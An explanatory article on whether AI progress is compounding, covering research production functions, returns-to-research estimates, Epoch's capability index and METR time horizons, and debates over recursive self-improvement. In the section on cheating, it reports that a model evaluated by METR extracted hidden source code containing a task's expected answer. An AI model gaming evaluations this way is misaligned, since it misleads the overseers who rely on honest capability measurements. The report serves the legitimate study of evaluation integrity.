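# Is AI progress compounding, and how far do frontier researchers think it has to go?

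## What it would mean for AI progress to compound

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) compounds when past gains make the next gains larger. Money in a savings account grows this way because each year's interest is added to the balance and earns interest too. AI progress already feeds back into itself in two ways. Researchers build on earlier findings about how to train models, and the models help people build their successors, for instance by writing code for experiments. People disagree about how strong these effects are, and the dispute is hard to follow because they use the word "compounding" for at least four different claims.

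### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. It is a neural network, made of layers of simple connected units that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers feed the network examples rather than writing out rules for it, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections (the weights) when the output is wrong.

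The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages. Developers first collect and clean immense amounts of text, images and other data. In pretraining, they run the network through billions or trillions of these examples, which gives it general knowledge and a command of language. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model. One of its main methods is reinforcement learning, in which the training software rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, and developers have used such tasks to train models that work through a problem in steps before they answer. Much of the improvement during 2025 came from post-training and from giving models more computing power during use,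 whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger pretraining runs.

Before committing to a final training run, researchers train many trial models to find out which changes to the design, the data or the training method help. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of the computing power, or "compute", that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024. The other 90% went to experiments and other training that did not directly shape a public product. Researchers therefore need compute for experiments as well as for training the final model.

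Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organisations attempt it. The best known are OpenAI (the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen) and Moonshot AI (Kimi) in China. Cunningham and colleagues report estimates that total staff at the frontier companies doubled or tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, and that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. With staff and chips growing this fast, models would probably have improved even if no model had ever helped with the research.

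But AI has already helped researchers find better algorithms for training neural networks, design a faster way of multiplying matrices, and write code for new AI systems, according to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Using one model to build another doesn't always advance the frontier. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". This spreads existing abilities cheaply but cannot directly produce a new best model, because it needs a stronger one to start with.

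### Four claims in one word

Someone who says that AI progress compounds may mean any of the following:

1. Steady compounding: gains build on earlier gains, and capability grows by the same percentage in each period.
2. Acceleration: that percentage is itself rising.
3. AI-driven acceleration: the percentage is rising because AI systems do part of the research.
4. Self-sustaining acceleration: the feedback is strong enough to keep progress speeding up without any growth in human effort or spending.

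Each claim asserts more than the one above it, and the evidence for one does not carry over to the next.

Progress can compound for decades without its growth rate increasing. A model's score on some measure might double every year for ten years and end up about a thousand times higher, with the tenth doubling taking as long as the first. The cause of that growth can't be identified from the curve alone. A company that triples its spending every year may see its results grow by a steady percentage even if none of its discoveries contributed to later ones.

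AI progress can accelerate without help from AI, for example if companies hire faster, buy chips faster or share their findings more widely. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) gives writing, printing and digital networks as familiar examples of wider sharing, because each preserved and spread knowledge and left people with less to rediscover. Progress per year can increase in these ways even if each improvement takes more work than the one before.

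Even when AI causes an acceleration, the acceleration may not sustain itself. Suppose a laboratory takes eight months to double the efficiency of its training software, and a new coding assistant cuts that to six. The next doubling is harder because the easy improvements have already been made. If the next assistant doesn't help enough to offset the added difficulty, the doubling time drifts back towards eight months unless the laboratory adds people or chips.

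Cunningham and colleagues set out to test whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration. They ask whether progress would still speed up if outside inputs, above all human labour and training compute, were held fixed. People can still work in the laboratory under this definition, as long as their number stops growing. Even a fully automated laboratory could slow down if new ideas became harder to find faster than its AI researchers improved. By the team's own rough calculation, the feedback from AI into AI research is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, though it appears to be strengthening. They also allow for "growth spurts", in which progress sustains its own acceleration for a while and then stalls on some part of the work that AI does not improve.

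The phrase "recursive self-improvement" is often used for all this, but it does not help much because its meaning varies. In a note for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the paper's contributors observe that some writers apply it to any feedback in which models help produce better models, others only to feedback that produces faster-than-exponential growth, and others only to improvement that runs with full autonomy. Two people can therefore agree on all the facts about what AI does in the laboratory and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

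### Exponential growth and growth that outruns it

Steady compounding, or exponential growth, differs from acceleration in that the growth rate stays constant even as the absolute gains get larger. For example, a quantity that doubles every 4 months doubles three times a year, so it reaches 8 times its starting level after one year, 64 times after two, and 512 times after three.

A second hypothetical quantity takes 7 months to double for the first time, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings take 7 months, 6.3 months, 5.67 months and so on, which adds up to 7 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 70 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into that span, so the quantity passes every finite level before month 70. The table gives the month in which each quantity reaches a given multiple of its starting level, with a constant 7-month doubling for comparison.

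| Multiple of the starting level | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | First doubling 7 months, each later one 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| about 1,000 (10 doublings) | 40 | 70 | 45.6 |
| about 1 million (20 doublings) | 80 | 140 | 61.5 |
| about 1 billion (30 doublings) | 120 | 210 | 67.0 |

The accelerating quantity overtakes the one with the constant 4-month doubling time only after month 52. A high growth rate is different from a rising one, and a short record can easily mislead anyone who confuses them.

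Shrinking doubling times do not always lead to such a wall. If the first doubling took 7 months, the second half of that, the third a third of it, and so on, the quantity would pass a billion times its starting level by month 28, far sooner than anything in the table. But the sum of those times has no limit, so the quantity never becomes infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* emphasizes this middle ground, where growth is faster than exponential but still finite at every date. It argues that feedback in AI comes in rounds, since each new system has to be designed, trained and tested before it can help with the next. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit into any period, and the curve cannot become vertical however large the gain in each round. A real laboratory would therefore depart from the 70-month example well before month 70.

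Charts of AI progress usually have a logarithmic vertical scale, on which equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. A quantity that grows by the same percentage each year appears as a straight line on such a chart. A straight line therefore shows exponential, or compound, growth. If the growth rate were increasing, the line would bend upwards.

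Some measures of progress are logarithmic, which makes them easy to misread. A chess player's Elo rating, for example, is the logarithm of their strength, which determines their odds of winning. Chess programs have gained Elo points at a roughly constant rate, so their progress is linear in Elo, but their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* finds the same ambiguity in overall measures of AI capability. Any claim that AI progress is exponential, or faster, therefore needs to specify the measure.

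### Good and Kurzweil

The British statistician I. J. Good made the best-known early statement of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so he argued that such a machine could design better ones, and that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". Good expected that "later machines will all be designed by ultra-intelligent machines".

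This is a claim of AI-driven acceleration. It also implies self-sustaining acceleration, because human designers drop out of the process. It contains no growth rate or mathematics. Good came closest to a definition in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), where he explained that by "explosive" he meant far faster than progress had ever been in any science. He guessed that the explosion would happen in 1978. The word "unquestionably" is the weak point. Cunningham and colleagues object that a machine that can design a better machine does not guarantee an explosion, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or something other than intelligence may limit the work.

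In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) supported his claim about acceleration by plotting the speed per dollar of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers on a logarithmic scale. The line curved upwards. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and it was doubling every year by the time he wrote.

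In Kurzweil's model, the power of computers is proportional to the stock of knowledge about building them, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the power of the computers available. These two assumptions produce steady compounding, or ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil got a rising growth rate only by also assuming that spending on computing grows exponentially. He regarded the spending as part of the feedback, because a technology that becomes more cost-effective attracts more money. Even so, his model does not show acceleration on a fixed budget, so it does not support the claim that progress can sustain its own acceleration. Kurzweil did expect machine intelligence to take over much of the research later and speed it up further. He also wrote that growth rates would stay finite, so his "Singularity", a period of change too fast for people to follow, differs from the mathematical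 singularity in the 70-month example.

### How fast, and how far

All four claims are about the speed of AI progress. It is a separate question how far AI still has to go before it can do a given thing, such as any intellectual work a person can do, but people often treat an answer to one question as an answer to the other.

At a doubling every 4 months, a goal 1,000 times beyond the present level is 40 months away, and a goal a million times beyond it is 80 months away. The growth rate is the same in both cases, so it does not indicate which goal is the right one. It also does not indicate whether growth has a ceiling, because many processes follow an S-curve, which rises almost exactly like an exponential at first and later flattens as it nears a limit. Kurzweil accepted that every particular technology follows such a curve, but his forecast relied on a new technology taking over each time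 an old one reached its limit. The early part of a curve cannot show whether that will happen.

The measure may also miss abilities that the goal requires. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current abilities as "jagged", meaning that systems excel at some difficult tasks but fail at others that seem simpler, such as counting the objects in an image. Cunningham and colleagues describe a possible "narrow" acceleration, in which AI improves faster and faster at making AI software more efficient, but its ability to do most other valuable work does not accelerate.

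Knowing how far AI has to go would not tell us how fast it will get there either. Even if every researcher agreed that two more discoveries were needed to reach human-level ability, those discoveries could take two years or thirty. Good already treated the two questions separately in 1962. He expected explosive progress once a sufficiently intelligent machine existed, but conceded that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. In that case, machines would translate languages and write music very quickly but mostly without inspiration. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed.

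## How research builds on earlier research, and why it gets harder

Each generation of AI researchers starts with the findings, software and trained models of the last. If this makes new findings easier, progress should speed up even if people do all the research and their number stays the same. But researchers also tend to make the easiest findings first, so later ones are harder. Accumulated knowledge can speed up progress by itself only if the first effect is stronger.

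The NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible, is a small example of how improvements build on each other. Contributors start from the current record-holder's code and try to beat it. According to the technology news site The Decoder, 82 successive improvements made training 33 times faster, or about 4.4% faster per step. If each step had added only 4.4% of the original speed, the total speedup would have been about 4.6 times. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each step, and both methods gave roughly 16 hours of human work per 1% of speedup. Most of those hours went into ideas that failed. METR stresses that the figure is very uncertain, and because it is an average, it doesn't show whether the latest 1% took more work than the first.

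### The research production function

Economists weigh the two effects with an equation that the American economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, building on a 1990 model by Paul Romer:

new knowledge per year = δ × L^λ × A^φ

- A is the stock of knowledge. Nobody can count ideas, so economists use a measure of what the ideas achieve. For AI this is often training efficiency: if researchers learn to train an equally good model with half the compute, A doubles.
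- L is research effort, for example the number of researchers.
- δ (delta) is a constant for how productive a researcher is.
- λ (lambda) describes what happens when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much. It is usually below 1, because some of them duplicate each other's work or spend time coordinating. If λ is 0.75, doubling the staff raises output by a factor of 2^0.75, or about 1.7.
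- φ (phi) is the net effect of past knowledge on new research. Better tools and methods push it up, and the depletion of easy ideas pushes it down. Economists call the depletion "fishing out".

Dividing both sides by A turns the equation into one for the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of knowledge = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β, where β = 1 − φ

Suppose the number of researchers stays fixed. If φ is above 1, β is negative, and the growth rate rises as knowledge accumulates. Accumulation by itself accelerates progress only in this case. If φ is exactly 1, as in Romer's model, β is zero and a constant staff produces constant percentage growth. If φ is below 1, β is positive and the growth rate falls as A rises. Past knowledge may still help, but not enough to keep percentage growth constant.

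The table follows a hypothetical field as its knowledge accumulates. The field has λ = 0.75 and φ = 0.5, so β is also 0.5. It starts with 100 researchers and a stock of knowledge of 100, which grows at 20% a year.

| Stock of knowledge | New knowledge per year with 100 researchers | Growth rate with 100 researchers | Researchers needed to keep growth at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 20% | 100 |
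| 200 | 28 | 14% | 159 |
| 400 | 40 | 10% | 252 |
| 800 | 57 | 7% | 400 |
| 1,600 | 80 | 5% | 635 |

In the last row, the same 100 people add four times as much knowledge each year as they did at the start, because they benefit from everything their predecessors learned. But the stock of knowledge is now 16 times larger, so their contribution raises it by only 5%. Research can therefore seem to be getting easier if you measure absolute gains, or harder if you measure percentage growth.

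The last column follows from a general rule. For the growth rate to stay constant, L^λ has to grow by the same percentage as A^β. The first grows at λ times the growth rate of effort, and the second at β times the growth rate of knowledge. Setting the two equal gives

long-run growth rate of knowledge = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of effort

The ratio λ ÷ β is the returns to research, or r. In the example, r is 1.5, so if staff numbers grow by 20% a year, knowledge grows by 30% a year in the long run. If hiring stops, the growth of knowledge slows towards zero. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes Jones's own account, in which technology allowed the human population to grow exponentially, and the growing population kept technology growing exponentially.

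*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also expresses r in doublings, as the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Progress by a fixed group of people can slow down even when r is above 1. The field in the table has an r of 1.5, and its growth rate falls from 20% to 5% when nobody joins. An r of 1 becomes a threshold when AI systems supply the research effort, because a gain in their efficiency then also adds to the effort.

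The equation also allows hiring to accelerate progress, with no special role for accumulation. When a field starts to hire faster, its growth rate climbs for some years towards a new long-run level. The frontier AI companies have hired so fast that the model would predict rapid and possibly accelerating progress there even if ideas were getting harder to find.

### What happened in other industries

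In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues looked for depletion of ideas in a range of industries, products and firms. They treated growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each one, so dividing the growth rate by the number of researchers gave productivity. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers.

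Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of components on a chip about every two years. They found that keeping up this pace had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributed less than an eighteenth as much to the growth rate. Chip designers had decades of accumulated knowledge by then and far better computers to design with, but the remaining problems had become harder faster than the tools improved. The team found the same rising effort and falling productivity everywhere it looked.

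The chip figures also show that research productivity can fall even when r is high. An 18-fold rise in research effort is a little over four doublings. Over roughly four decades, chip density that doubles every two years doubles about 20 times. By this crude arithmetic, each doubling of effort went with almost five doublings of density.

Returns were far lower for the United States economy as a whole, where Bloom and colleagues' central estimate implies an r of about 0.32. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, checked this by dividing productivity growth from 1948 to 2014 (1.41% a year) by growth in research effort (5.15% a year), which gives 0.27. The value of r ranges from about 0.3 for the economy to nearly 5 for chips, which is a good reason not to apply another industry's value to AI.

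Erdil and colleagues also question how much the economy-wide data can prove. They fitted the Jones equation to the same series and could not rule out, at the usual statistical thresholds, that λ was zero, which would mean that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity growth. Productivity and research effort rose together so closely (the correlation was about 0.97) that 67 years of data were worth only about three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. They cite other critics who argue that the results change with reasonable alternative measures of research effort, especially for Moore's law.

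This criticism casts more doubt on the precise numbers than on the general finding that ideas get harder to find. Erdil and colleagues accept that this finding should be reliable if λ is well above zero, and few people believe that research contributes nothing to technology. They also summarise two earlier reviews of the wider literature, one that found weakly diminishing returns to a larger stock of ideas and another that found fairly strong diminishing returns to extra research effort. Cunningham and colleagues likewise put φ "well below 1" in traditional industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

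### Estimates for software

Software might behave differently, since a programmer can test an idea in hours and copy a successful one at no cost. The best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers test every proposed change in many games. Erdil and colleagues used 255 measurements of its efficiency (how little computing it needed to play at a given strength) between 2013 and 2024. They measured research effort by the number of tests the project completed each day.

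They estimated β at 0.48, with a standard error of 0.07, and λ at 0.39. Each doubling of the program's efficiency cut its growth rate by about 28% if testing stayed the same, and doubling the testing raised the growth rate by about 31%. The resulting r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be above or below 1. There is much firmer evidence that β is above zero, which means that in this one well-documented program, accumulated knowledge did not make up for the loss of easy improvements.

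Stockfish also shows how a shortcut for estimating r can mislead. Its efficiency grew by 55% a year and its testing by 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, about three times the estimate from the full record. This calculation is exact only when effort and output have both settled into steady exponential growth, but in many fields it is the only one the available data allow.

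For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had just one figure each, the average rate of improvement over a period. They measured effort by counting the different authors who published on the subject. With so little data, they had to start with a very broad assumption about r, centred on 1 with a 90% range from about 0.03 to 37, then narrow it using that one figure. The table gives their results.

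| Field | Period | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (number of training examples needed) | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (a method for optimising plans under constraints) | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

All four central estimates are above 1, but only the range for logic solvers excludes values below 1. The values for the two AI fields could easily be above or below 1. The starting assumption also allowed only positive values of β, which mean that ideas get harder to find, so the method could not have shown the opposite. The table therefore gives some evidence about how much progress a growing field gets for its effort, but none about whether knowledge alone could accelerate AI research.

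Later estimates for language models, which measure research effort by counting published papers, also have a central value above 1 and a wide range. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, reuses Erdil and colleagues' earlier estimate of r for software, 1.25, so it is not independent support for that value. It allows for roughly a tenfold uncertainty in the exponent it derives from this estimate.

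### Did the researchers or their computers do it?

The most serious problem with these estimates is that they count only people, although AI researchers have had far more compute for experiments each year. All the progress that came from the additional experiments is therefore attributed to the researchers. Erdil and colleagues list this among the ways to misjudge research effort.

Rough figures for OpenAI show how much r depends on the way research effort is measured. Between 2022 and 2025, its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold. If the training efficiency of language models tripled each year, r is about 1.3 measured against staff alone and about 0.85 against compute alone. With compute counting for two-thirds of research effort and staff for one-third, which is close to how OpenAI divided its research budget, r is about 0.96. The record of steady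 growth doesn't show which weights are right, because staff and compute rose together.

The weights matter even more for predicting what would happen if only staff or only compute grew. With a two-thirds weight on compute, doubling the staff without buying more chips raises research effort by only 26%. The returns to adding people alone are then a third of r, so for computer vision they fall from 1.44 to 0.48. If each experiment strictly requires a certain amount of compute, adding people without adding chips would not increase research effort.

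*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated how easily AI companies can substitute researchers for compute. In its main model they can do so easily, which would mean that a shortage of chips need not hold up research. But the paper warns that compute may remain a bottleneck if progress depends on experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Its data on research compute and wages were also limited. How much compute limits research depends on whether methods that succeed in small models also succeed in large ones, which company accounts do not record.

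Effort is also hard to measure because it is unclear which researchers to count. Language models use residual connections, which let information skip layers of the network, but computer vision researchers popularised them first. Counting only language researchers misses that work, while counting everyone in AI includes many people whose work never affected language models. Erdil and colleagues point out that this choice matters most in new fields, where a narrowly defined group of specialists starts from almost nothing and grows much faster than the broader community. The narrow count therefore gives a lower estimate of r than the broad count. People also move into a field because it looks promising, so growth in effort may be partly a result of progress rather than a cause of it.

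Experiments could get around some of this because they don't need a long historical record. The compute-bottleneck paper describes plans for randomised trials to measure how far labour can replace compute. In such a trial, researchers of similar skill would work on the same task with randomly assigned amounts of compute, so any difference in their results would come from the compute. Another experiment would take improvements that people found in small models and test them at increasing sizes. A third would change the algorithm while holding the training data fixed, and then the reverse, to learn how much of the progress credited to better algorithms comes from better data. But a test at the largest scale costs as much as a frontier training run, so few companies could run one, and a trial lasting weeks might miss ideas that take years to develop.

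### Easy ideas in a young field

Modern AI is a young field compared with chip design or agriculture. In the equation as it stands, when β is positive, a young field grows quickly because its A is small and easy ideas are still abundant, but its growth slows as it matures. This differs from the common conclusion that AI's progress will accelerate because the field is young. Suppose the field in the first table is new enough to grow by 60% a year while its staff grows by 20%. Its long-run growth rate is still only 30%, so its growth will slow towards that rate.

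For accumulation to be the stronger effect, φ would have to be above 1 for at least part of the field's life. This is possible if early discoveries help later research a great deal while using up only a small part of what there is to find. For example, the first good software library might save every later researcher months of work while thousands of easy experiments remain untried.

A small change to the equation captures this. Suppose that effort stays constant and that the growth rate is proportional both to the square root of A and to the share of possible ideas that people haven't yet found. If the field begins with 1% of those ideas, its growth rate nearly quadruples by the time it has found a third of them. The rate then falls as fewer ideas remain, and when the field has found 81%, it is less than half its peak. The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them very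 much. A field can speed up for a long time as knowledge accumulates and then slow down, even if the people and the rules stay the same.

Depletion can also reverse. In 2020, after years of refining older methods, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to judge chess positions. The program's efficiency jumped, and this idea from machine learning gave them a new set of improvements to work on. The Jones equation has no term for new approaches, so Erdil and colleagues had to model the jump as a random event. Kurzweil's forecast depended on new approaches continuing to appear.

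*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) builds on the common metaphor of low-hanging fruit, comparing an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The metaphor is also useful for human researchers. A large number of easy discoveries is evidence that there were plenty to find, but it is little evidence of how many are left. Researchers who call AI an early field may be right about how much remains to be found and still be wrong to expect discoveries to come faster and faster.

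To tell whether a field is speeding up because its results build on each other, or only because it is young and well funded, one would have to measure its growth rate while research effort stayed constant. The frontier companies have never held their effort constant for long, and increases as large as theirs could hide either a rise or a fall in how much each researcher's work contributes.

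## Whether measured capability is rising faster than before

If AI progress is accelerating for any reason, the abilities of the best models should be rising faster than before. A single test rarely shows this, because models often go from failing it to near-perfect scores within a year or two, after which it can't measure further gains. Researchers therefore rely mainly on two measures that cover many years of models: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI publishes, and METR's time horizon. Both began to rise faster around 2024. The evidence that they have sped up again since then is much weaker.

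### How Epoch builds the ECI

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for testing models. The ECI combines dozens of benchmarks into one score per model. A simple average would not work, because few models take the same tests: old models would fail almost everything in the newest benchmarks, and new models would get almost everything right in the oldest. Epoch therefore estimates the ability of the models and the difficulty of the benchmarks together, using the formula

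expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale.
- α (alpha) is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones.
- σ (sigma) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1.

When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above it 88%.

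Epoch starts with only the scores and estimates the three unknowns for all models and benchmarks so that the formula reproduces those scores as closely as possible. Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose model 1 scores 40% on an easy benchmark and model 2 scores 60%. With an α of 1, model 2 is 0.8 units more capable. On a harder benchmark, model 2 scores 10% and model 3 scores 50%, a gap of 2.2 units, so model 3 is 3 units above model 1. Epoch then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

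The ECI's zero point is a convention, so a score of 150 isn't "25% better" than a score of 120. As with Elo ratings, each extra point multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed factor. If scores rise by the same number of points every year, those odds compound.

### How METR builds the time horizon

METR's researchers introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the time that people typically take over tasks the model completes half the time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the procedure:

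1. People with relevant expertise do the tasks, and METR records how long they take. The original tasks came from three collections of software and research work and took people between one second and 16 hours.
2. Each model attempts each task about eight times.
3. METR fits a curve for each model that gives its chance of success at every task length. The lengths are on a logarithmic scale.
4. METR reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

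METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which it obtains by reading the same curve at 80%, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The curve has almost the same form as the ECI formula:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time people need for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logarithm of h takes the place of capability, and the logarithm of t takes the place of difficulty. Epoch has to infer difficulty from the models' scores, whereas METR measures it by timing people.

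Progress on this measure is steady when the doubling time is constant. A 12-hour horizon applies to tasks like those in METR's collection, not to every job that takes a person 12 hours. It also doesn't mean that the model works for 12 hours.

### The break in 2024

In their first paper, METR's researchers found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that OpenAI's o3 had reached about 110 minutes. They suspected that the trend had been faster since 2024. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, separately estimated shorter doubling times in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. METR (2026) then revised its tasks for Time Horizon 1.1 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 earlier models.

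| Tasks | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months |
| Original (Greenblatt) | 2024 | about 185 days |
| Original (Greenblatt) | January to August 2025 | about 135 days |
| Time Horizon 1.1 (METR) | since 2019 | 196 days |
| Time Horizon 1.1 (METR) | since 2023 | 131 days |
| Time Horizon 1.1 (METR) | since 2024 | 89 days |

Most of the re-estimated horizons stayed within their old margins of error, but the recent doubling time was much shorter than Greenblatt's figures. Part of the difference comes from models released after August 2025, and part may come from the new tasks. The doubling time is evidently more sensitive to the choice of models and tasks than any one model's horizon is. In March 2026 METR also corrected its modelling, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. At one doubling every four months, 20% is less than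 six weeks of progress, so the correction lengthens recent doubling times slightly but does not eliminate the speed-up.

Epoch found a similar break in the ECI. With data up to December 2025, it placed the change in April 2024 and estimated that the best score rose about 90% faster afterwards, at roughly 15 points a year instead of 8.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested more thoroughly whether capability is rising faster than before. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, meaning a constant rate of improvement. Another was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models (those trained to work through a problem in steps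 before answering) and one for all others. A third allowed a single bend. The other five became steadily steeper, and the most extreme of them reached infinity at a finite date.

A flexible curve can fit almost any past data, so Epoch judged the curves by their forecasts. It fitted each curve to the data up to a given date, measured the error in its predictions for the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. It also removed individual data points to see whether a different curve would then forecast best, and tried four ways of preparing the data, such as including only models that set a new record.

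The constant rate clearly did worse on three of the four measures. The pair of lines gave the best forecasts overall. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But on each individual measure, several of the steepening curves did nearly as well, so the test could not establish the exact shape of the growth.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests this is because the benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Also, only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change.

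The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics. Epoch warns that progress on abilities whose results are harder to check may not have sped up as much. The split between the two groups of models also does not identify a single cause, because developers also began using more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer at about the same time.

### One step up, or a rate that is still rising

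On the evidence so far, reasoning models may have moved progress from one steady rate to a higher one, or they may have been an early part of a continuing acceleration. Since late 2024, the ECI should have risen in a straight line if the first is right and curved upwards if the second is.

So far, measured capability seems to be rising at a steady rate. The November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* describes a linear rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Individual scores give a similar rate. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, according to Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. That is a rise of about 15 points a year, or 16 if Astra's score is 167, which Epoch has also published.

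These numbers are hard to reconcile with a recent doubling of the public rate, but they can't rule out a small increase. If the rate had been 14 points a year until April 2026 and had then doubled, the best score in September would have been about 171, five points above the actual one. But if the rate had gradually risen by 20% over the 13 months between GPT-5 and Astra, the best score would have been only about 1.5 points higher than under a constant rate. That difference is too small to detect. Lee's scores for the three leading models ranged from 162 to 166, and the date on which a company releases a model can shift the apparent rate by more than a 20% rise would.

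The time horizon should be more sensitive, but METR's tasks are now too easy to measure the best models well. Few of them take people longer than 16 hours, so it is hard to tell where a very capable model starts to fail. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. METR could say only that the next record-holder, Claude Mythos Preview, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and it considers measurements above that length unreliable with its current tasks.

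Cheating also makes capability harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on whether METR counted such attempts as successes, failures or neither. For Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) instead relied on five separate tests of difficult work, including a version of the NanoGPT speedrun with a limited budget.

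METR replaced its chart on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's evaluations of public models, which now include tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original collection. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. Exponential growth is consistent with a steady growth rate.

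### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

The best public evidence for a second speed-up came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview two months after releasing Claude Opus 4.6. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, examined this evidence in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. On the AECI, Anthropic's version of the index, Mythos represented about six months of normal progress in two months.

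Anthropic's estimate of how much its capability trend had steepened depended on where it placed the bend. Progress became 1.86 times as fast if the bend was at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it was one model later, at Opus 4.6. Moving the bend by one model more than doubled the estimate, so the result depends almost entirely on Mythos.

Other analysts converted Mythos's score to the public ECI and got about 161, which was roughly on trend. A reader of Todd's article pointed out that both results use the same data from Anthropic. They differ because the AECI chart compares Mythos only with Anthropic's earlier models, while the public chart includes OpenAI and Google. Anthropic had been behind on the ECI, so Mythos could be a large jump for the company even if it was an ordinary advance for the industry.

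Todd thought the jump was most likely a fluke, catch-up, or the result of an unusually large training run that Anthropic could not keep repeating. He couldn't rule out that models were acquiring general skills for long tasks or that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research. He also named later results to look for, including whether Mythos would reach an 80% time horizon of about six hours and whether the next one or two major models would be above the ECI trend.

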